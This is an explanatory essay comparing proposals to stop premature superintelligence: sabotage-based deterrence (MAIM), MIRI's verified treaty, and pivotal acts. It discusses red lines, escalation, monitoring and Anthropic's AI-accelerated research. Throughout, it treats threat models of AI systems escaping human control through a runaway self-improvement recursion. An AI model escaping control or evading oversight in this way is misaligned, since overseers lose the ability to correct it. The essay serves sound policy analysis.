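# AI deterrence, a verified treaty and pivotal acts: what each would forbid, who would enforce it and what it leaves uncovered

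## What are the three proposals, and what are they meant to prevent?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would probably come first, would perform those tasks at about human level. Several leading AI companies say they aim to go beyond human level. Some people who study the consequences expect a disaster if the companies succeed too soon, because the system might escape human control or its owner might gain power over everyone else.

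Three families of proposals are meant to prevent that. States could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Governments could sign a treaty that limits how large an AI anyone may train, and send inspectors to check. Or a single actor could reach powerful AI first and use it to stop all the others. Each proposal involves a prohibition and someone to enforce it, including the last, in which one group or government would impose the prohibition on the whole world.

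### Where the proposals came from

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the sabotage proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper was published. It warns of a race between states. If one state makes an all-out bid for superintelligence and loses control of what it builds, every other state is in danger too. If it keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly, an advantage large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Rivals lose either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, by hacking, through insiders or, as a last resort, by striking the data centre. The paper calls these maiming attacks. It argues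 that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, so MAIM is partly a forecast of how states will behave and partly advice on keeping that behaviour from ending in war.

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by threatening a harmful response. It needs a red line, the activity that triggers the response, and the other side has to believe that the threat is feasible and serious. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, distinguishes two kinds of threat. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment aims to leave the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeds, as economic sanctions do. Ruining a rival's AI project is denial, while attacking its ports because it started one would be punishment. MAIM's higher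 levels of escalation, which include threats to assets unrelated to AI, cross into punishment.

In November 2025 the same institute published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have a different fear, that someone will build ASI before developers know how to make sure a powerful AI has the goals they intend (the alignment problem). They think developers are on track for this outcome, and that it would plausibly lead to human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research, for decades if necessary. The draft is global because they estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both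 countries without enforcement elsewhere perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

The pivotal act is an older and less official idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the phrase for a decisive action, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic one. His original definition is broader and covers any act that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". One participant in these debates recalls, in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, first hearing the term discussed in 2020 and seeing it spread after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. The idea comes from a worry that restraint does not last. Chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods, so if one careful group could build a dangerous AI but holds back, several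 less careful groups will be able to build one a couple of years later. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to stop them.

Andrew Critch, a critic of pivotal acts, suggests in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions acting together might achieve the same change of course while taking less extreme risks. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a government-led version of a pivotal act in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mainly to warn against it. In this "US National Project", the US government races to ASI and uses its lead to suppress every competing project.

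The families overlap, and one article by Yudkowsky contains elements of two of them. On 29 March 2023 he responded in TIME to an open letter that asked AI labs for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He thought this was too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Most of this reappears in MIRI's draft treaty, and the airstrike would sit near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, which came two years later.

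Some readers took the article as a call for nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky denied in notes of 30 and 31 March. He meant that the coalition should destroy such a data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody miscalculated. He also defended the distinction between lawful force, on which every law and treaty ultimately rests, and unlawful violence. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, which makes a threat against a country that has not signed extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

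All three families of proposals involve force. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as toothless and add that states will break treaties unless they are backed by a threat of force, which is close to what Yudkowsky had written earlier. Under MIRI's draft treaty, members may sabotage, seize or attack a forbidden project as "Protective Actions". The proposals differ mostly in what would trigger the use of force and who would decide to use it.

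### Training, computation and self-improvement

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, sometimes trillions of them. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does its tasks well. Inference is running the finished model, for example when someone asks a chatbot a question. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors enforcing a ban would have some hope of finding. But Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, the rules must also cover its use, which requires more invasive controls.

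The amount of computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 96 years to train DeepSeek-V3, and ten thousand would need about three and a half days. Training takes longer in practice because chips run below their rated speed.

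FLOP are only a proxy for what a model can do, because algorithmic progress (better methods) lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation required has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁴ next year and about 4 × 10²² after four years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress. A cap on computation therefore permits more capable models every year unless someone lowers it or slows the research.

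Research could also go much faster if AIs took it over. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term intelligence recursion for AIs doing all AI research and development, with each generation designing the next. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, it could be copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state running such a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, partly because nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking that same loss of control. They also think states will want to try, since a recursion could deliver a strategic monopoly. Intelligence recursion is their leading example of what should provoke sabotage.

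### Five dangers

Between them, these authors fear sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, strategic monopoly, misuse by terrorists and war between great powers.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could happen suddenly, through a runaway recursion or because one person releases a capable agent without safeguards. It could also happen gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AIs because competitors who do so get ahead, until people have lost the skills to take the decisions back and switching the systems off would wreck the economy. Because each step looks sensible at the time, there is no single act to forbid, which makes gradual loss of control hard to prohibit. Barnett and Scher's list of core risks is otherwise similar but has no separate entry for it.

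A private company, not only a state, could hold a strategic monopoly. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course a private company will probably build ASI first, and that between one and ten people might control it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure. A monopoly would also remove the protection of those deterrents, and an AI that could locate every missile submarine would go some way towards doing that.

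Terrorists need much less than this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had limited expertise but still killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The fear is that a similar group could get step-by-step help from an AI in designing a pathogen.

War could result from the other dangers or from attempts to prevent them. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the temptation to strike before a rival gets too strong. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as equally high in a world of mutual sabotage threats and under a US National Project.

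MAIM is meant chiefly to prevent a strategic monopoly and, almost as importantly, a sudden loss of control; either threat would be a reason to strike. It leaves terrorism to a separate nonproliferation programme, which would keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The draft treaty is meant mainly to prevent a sudden loss of control, with protection against war, misuse and mass unemployment as an added benefit. Advocates of a pivotal act also fear loss of control most, but they doubt that governments will agree to stop. The act they propose would give whoever carried it out something close to a strategic monopoly, at least for a while.

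### Seven questions for any prohibition

To understand a prohibition, one can ask what it forbids, whom it binds, where the line falls, how anyone would notice a breach, who responds, with what, and when the prohibition ends. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, is fairly clear on these points. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in 1974, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for numerical caps.

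| Question | Answer in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Large underground tests of nuclear weapons; explosions for peaceful purposes fall under a separate agreement |
| Whom does it bind? | The United States and the Soviet Union, wherever they have jurisdiction or control |
| Where does the line fall? | At a yield of 150 kilotons, from 31 March 1976 |
| How would anyone notice a breach? | Each side watches with its own technical means; a later protocol added on-site measurement for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons |
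| Who responds? | The other party |
| With what? | Questions and consultation, and in the extreme case withdrawal; the treaty sets no penalty |
| When does it end? | After five years, renewable; a party may also withdraw at six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

The limit ruled out tests of a size that both countries had been conducting. A 1976 White House text, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, records that each had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would keep to the limit before the treaty was ratified, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but it came into force only on 11 December 1990, after they had agreed on new verification rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits joint verification experiments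 with bringing that about.

A cap on AI training would be harder to make work than the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, whereas the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from far away, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. The two governments could also tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which they allowed for because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly. Scher and colleagues think that even one successful breach of a cap on AI training, by anyone anywhere, would be too many.

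## What would sabotage-based deterrence forbid?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a great power may not seek a strategic monopoly or run a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, and it should not fortify its data centres against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "destabilizing AI projects" without defining them, so a reader has to piece these rules together from different parts of their paper. MAIM has no treaty text and no numerical limit comparable to the 150 kilotons set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

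### Monopoly, recursion and fortification

The clearest case of a bid for monopoly is the Manhattan Project for superintelligence proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the US government sending AI chips to a desert compound with the stated goal of dominating the world, and they expect that China would not wait for the result. The prohibition covers the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In one of their scenarios, the US keeps control of its AIs but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and China still condemns the project as a severe escalation.

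Most projects will not announce such a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way and eventually aim to build superintelligence. They do not suggest sabotaging these projects yet, so aiming for superintelligence is not by itself a breach. But they also write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, and that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. Taken literally, this lets the most nervous rival decide what counts as a breach, and a country could commit one just by getting too far ahead. This may be a good forecast of how states behave, but a government could not use it to tell whether its own plans were allowed.

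An intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all AI research and development, is a more specific target because it is an activity rather than an ambition. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the allies of a state that started a recursion would have cause for alarm, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

The objection to fortified data centres is less obvious, since fortification harms nobody by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues explain it by analogy with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had much reason to strike. A shield that stopped the retaliation would have removed that restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, which left each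 open to the other's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues would like similar "formal understandings" about data centres. Rivals can watch a data centre for a while if they know they can still sabotage it, but if the owner starts to bury it, they have to decide quickly whether to act.

They doubt that burying a data centre would work. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during excavation. But even a rumour of such a plan might frighten a rival into acting. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state fortifies its project after rivals have warned it and asked for negotiations, the rivals can take its hostile intentions as confirmed.

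The comparison with the 1972 missile treaty is imperfect. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, while MAIM rests on pre-emption. The treaty preserved each side's ability to respond to an attack. Governments seem less likely to sign an agreement against hardening, because it would preserve their rivals' ability to attack them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise AI companies to secure themselves against well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, but not to try to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. Keeping those services out could take years. It would also require removing Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and moving everyone else to an isolated site, which rivals might read as preparation for a bid for dominance. In practice, it is hard to defend against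 one group and not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies patch known software flaws, and they note that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most of these companies. A company that finds and fixes such a flaw keeps out both terrorists and foreign governments.

### What stays allowed

MAIM would allow most work on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use talks and inspections to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services such as chatbots. Companies could keep training better models. Governments could subsidise chip factories, and should, because the West depends on Taiwan for its best chips.

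Military AI is allowed too. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to secure their supply of drones and to use AI in command and in hacking. They would require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but not for every minor engagement. The line between permitted military AI and a forbidden superweapon is unclear. In their appendix, they list three capabilities that deserve particular attention: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Yet in the main text they recommend building AI systems that hack faster and more cheaply than people.

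For now, MAIM would forbid a recursion that one state runs alone and in a hurry. It would permit AI-assisted research, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe a recursion as distinct from "current AI-assisted AI R&D". They can imagine allowing a slow recursion in calmer times, supervised by several states that have agreed how to share the benefits.

### Why recursion is the red line

In theory, 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human pace would do the work of a million researchers, but in this example Hendrycks and colleagues suppose only a tenfold overall speedup.

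The gap between a million and ten has a plausible explanation. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and copying the researchers does not produce more chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a simple economic model of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter about equally. If the computation stays fixed, then

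speedup in finding better methods = √(speedup in research labour).

If all research labour ran 100 times faster, better methods would arrive ten times as fast, though this is only a reasonable guess. It happens to match the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues chose without deriving it, and it leaves out any gain from the 10,000 copies. Cotra thinks extra people add much less than extra speed, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done per hour as one person. Ideas also get harder to find, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

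Its consequences would still be large. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Ten years of such progress in a single year would cut it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A single H100 chip, which would otherwise need 96 years to train DeepSeek-V3, could then train an equally capable model in about 14 hours. The trend may well not continue that far, but a rival could hardly count on it stopping.

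Two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could widen that gap from months to years. Suppose China is six months behind when the United States begins a tenfold recursion. A year later the United States has made ten years of progress and China has made one, so the gap is nine and a half years. This is the argument for a rival to act against the recursion rather than wait until another state has a monopoly, when the rival's nuclear deterrent might no longer work.

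Hendrycks and Khoja add that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. MAIM's red line therefore conflicts with the stated plans of the companies it would have to restrain.

### What nonproliferation forbids, and to whom

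Threats work on actors with something to lose, but terrorists may have nothing that others can threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a second pillar, nonproliferation, which tries to limit what "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) can do instead of what they intend. It would forbid them from having advanced AI chips or the weights (the trained parameters) of any model that could help them make weapons of mass destruction.

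Rogue actors will not obey such a rule, so the duties fall on those who might supply them. Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Buyers with a good record might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Chips could carry built-in software that estimates their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and disables them in the wrong country. AI companies would guard their weights, check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology, and block requests about weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would not require a licence to develop AI, because they think best practice changes too fast for one. They prefer government testing and legal liability.

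One rule would bind the great powers as well. States would agree not to release the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist, much as the Biological Weapons Convention commits them not to develop germ weapons, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Under the two pillars together, a great power could build such a model and keep it unpublished, whereas running a recursion would provoke sabotage even if no weights leaked.

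### How clear must a red line be?

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, says a red line works only if nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, and if the other side can monitor it and communicate it clearly. He argues that a recursion comes too late to serve as a red line, because once AIs capable of one are in use, acceptable uses such as autonomous software development are only a short step from a decisive weapon. A state can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis sees the same problem in Ukraine and Taiwan.

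Abecassis considers forbidding companies from building AIs that could run a recursion, as well as from running one, and finds that this does not help much. Models tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a company that trains a better programmer will probably get a better AI researcher as well. Developers cannot predict how good the next model will be at a given task, and they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. He would rather forbid something much earlier and easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also forbid much of what MAIM allows, including continuing to train better models.

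Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also constrain people without defining exactly what is reasonable. They agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they think governments can start from a rough line and refine it in continuing talks. If the talks fail, the other side would learn from an early, limited act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

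The examples give the conclusion only weak support. A state that blacks out a rival's power grid knows it is attacking, and so does everyone else, but a laboratory that gives its AIs slightly more of the work each month may not notice that it has crossed a line. "Reasonable" works as a legal standard partly because courts settle disputed cases and later courts follow those rulings, whereas two rival governments would have only each other's reactions to go by. Talks could settle some disputes, as a court does, but the two sides would still need something they could both measure.

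Abecassis's two complaints also apply to different scenarios, because a sudden recursion would happen at a recognisable moment but leave no time to respond, while a gradual one would leave time but have no such moment.

### How much AI research AIs already do

The automation of AI development looks gradual so far. The best evidence is about Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because it has disclosed figures and let outsiders in. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic publication, Favaro and Clark (2026) write of an AI that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously: "We are not there yet". But by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still set the goals for engineering work, but they no longer have to specify how to reach them.

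Waldvogel (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from zero in February. Leading meant that people only supervised and gave high-level direction. The share of Anthropic's AI research done by AIs was above 80% if one counts code, about a quarter if one counts work that AIs lead, and zero if one counts only fully autonomous work, which is the measure MAIM's red line uses.

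The evidence on speed points to a different conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR had more persuasive evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

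A doubling is well short of the tenfold speedup in the recursion example, but Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that it implies a much larger change in how fast people work. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so for overall progress to double, methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold speedup in labour, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas raises it to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold. If Cotra is right, research labour at Anthropic is already around ten times as fast as it was, a tenth of the hundredfold pace in the example, while a human is still formally in charge of all of it. METR (2026) had objected in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

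People still seem to contribute mostly judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, published in November. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on an extrapolation in which Anthropic's research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. He also notes that the acceleration is much easier to see once the data include unreleased models. With data from public models only, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and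 otherwise kept its old pace.

A red line could limit the speed of AI progress instead of forbidding full autonomy. Anthropic's safety rules include a similar threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, this threshold is a number. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but in a private version of the same report it called a true figure above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning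 threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that it already had.

So the company and well-informed outsiders, some with weeks of access to its internal data, could not settle whether it was above or below a numerical threshold. A foreign government would usually have less information than they did.

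"Fully autonomous" still means something, and Anthropic says it has not crossed that line. But outsiders can no longer see when a company crosses it, if they ever could. A laboratory could keep one employee to approve each new model and stay outside the definition while running at nearly full speed. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that thorough human review limits AI research to human speed. This suggests that the thoroughness of the review, which is very hard to judge from abroad, matters more than whether a human is present.

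The evidence from 2026 supports Abecassis on small steps. It is more favourable to Hendrycks and Khoja on timing, because the acceleration at Anthropic has been building for about a year, long enough for governments to have talked about it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier red lines with wider safety margins, once there is enough transparency to enforce them. Such lines could, for example, limit how much research AIs may lead or how many chips may run AI researchers. The earlier states drew them, the closer MAIM would come to the regime that Abecassis wants to replace it with.

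## Could the threat of sabotage enforce that prohibition?

Under MAIM, any state that finds a rival's AI project intolerable may enforce the prohibition itself. That state collects the evidence, decides whether the project has gone too far and carries out the response, even though it will usually be competing with the state it accuses. No court reviews its decision, and the two states need not agree on the facts.

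In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. In their view, the unilateral and coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and a state that threatens to sabotage it is trying to keep some balance of power. That answer is fair if the bid is real, but the state making the threat alone decides whether it is. That state has to judge from abroad the kind of question that METR and Anthropic could not settle up close.

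In most of these papers, the United States leads and China is the enforcer. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models. An understanding between the United States and China about which projects to tolerate would not bind Russia.

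### The escalation ladder

The threats escalate in five steps, starting with states spying on each other's AI projects. The second step is covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for a fault, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and their power supply, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker learn whether a mild measure is enough. It also makes later threats more credible. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so the United States might mistake a sudden Chinese threat of missile strikes for a bluff.

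Secrecy weakens the lower rungs. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a victim may be unable to tell who attacked it, whereas everybody knows who launched a nuclear missile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because a company that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur is. This seems right, but they also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the engineers will look for a bug. Even if they find an intruder, they may not learn which government was responsible or what it objected to. Covert sabotage can slow a project down, but it is a poor way to warn a rival. An open attack would be a clearer warning but would invite retaliation.

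### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis, in MIRI's critique, draws up a checklist for successful deterrence, based partly on earlier work by Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain the line clearly.
4. Its rival believes that it can carry out the threat.
5. Its rival believes that it is willing to, in spite of the costs to itself.
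6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits at all.

He illustrates the terms with Taiwan. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, the red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat is possible military intervention combined with severe economic damage. The United States stays vague about how it would respond, but an invasion would be easy to notice.

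MAIM does badly on the first condition in the checklist, because a laboratory can approach full automation of its research in small steps and the two sides may not agree on where the line is. The remaining conditions concern what rivals can see and destroy, what they would dare to do, and how much the other side wants what it stands to gain.

### Missed breakthroughs and the demand for inspections

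Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to identify banned weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no comparable measurement for AI that would reveal a dangerous result before it happens.

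Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) develops this into the most detailed critique of MAIM's monitoring. A state can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when the chips were for a national cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design that let China reach superintelligence first.

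The United States has already missed something like this design on a small scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and hardware than American models of similar quality. Officials who had served under Biden and Trump said it surprised them. Arnold attributes this to governments mostly counting chips, computing power and data centres, which misses improvements in algorithms, model design and the use of data. The mistake was not a disaster, because R1 brought China closer to the United States without putting it ahead. But DeepSeek published its model, which a government making a bid for monopoly would not do.

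Spying is also easier for China than for the United States. China can get into American laboratories fairly easily because their security is poor, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as one reason MAIM is feasible. American spies have a harder job, according to Arnold, because leading Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own citizens, although many of those companies do publish their models. Either government could put out false reports that understate its progress. According to Delaney, laboratories also have a reason not to shut foreign spies out completely, because rivals who can see and hack less are more likely to turn to missiles.

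A spy who learns how far a rival has got can also copy its methods, so Arnold fears that monitoring would speed up the race. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would help prevent a strategic monopoly, but it would make a loss of control more likely, since two governments would then have the dangerous model.

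Hendrycks and colleagues hope to get beyond spying, and write that the threat of a maiming attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular. Suppose China demands that the United States admit inspectors, and threatens to sabotage any intelligence recursion it finds if the United States refuses. The United States refuses. China still does not know whether a recursion is going on, so it can either attack on suspicion, and perhaps hit a data centre that runs chatbots, or do nothing and show that its threat was empty. The United States can foresee this, so it has little reason to let the inspectors in.

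China could avoid this circularity by punishing the refusal itself, which it can see. It would then have to attack AI projects that are not known to be dangerous, or targets outside AI. Abecassis thinks that this seems to have no precedent, that states would resist it as blackmail, and that nobody could take information obtained this way at face value. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to come first and inspections to be added later. That sequence avoids the circularity only if the espionage is good enough to make the early threats believable, and Arnold doubts that it is.

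### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis's doubts about capability are mostly practical. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they will probably notice tampering, and they can restore an earlier saved version. Damaging the chips is difficult too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Data centres contain different kinds of hardware under different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

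Abecassis has also watched people play two tabletop exercises, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he concedes that the sample is small.

Hendrycks and Khoja see the same industry as fragile. Leading AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. The supply chains for the best chips are so delicate that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Delaney adds that China might not need to destroy anything, because if it tampered with American training runs, or merely claimed to have, the United States might no longer trust its own models with military work and so lose much of its advantage.

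This disagreement is partly about the size of the target. Mazarr is thinking of the whole American AI industry, which is spread across the country. A recursion that needed most of one company's chips might depend on a few sites. Sabotage has a better chance of interrupting one project than of stopping a country from starting another.

The best recent evidence comes from a war that had little to do with superintelligence. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates early on 1 March 2026, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. An analysis from Georgia Tech describes this as the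 first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

Drones can put a large data centre out of action, and some governments are willing to send them. But Iran was already at war and its targets were just across the Gulf, whereas China would be attacking a data centre in Virginia from much farther away and in peacetime. Iran's strikes also show how hard it is to confine the damage to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people, but banks that depend on those data centres would still lose service.

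### Would anyone dare to attack?

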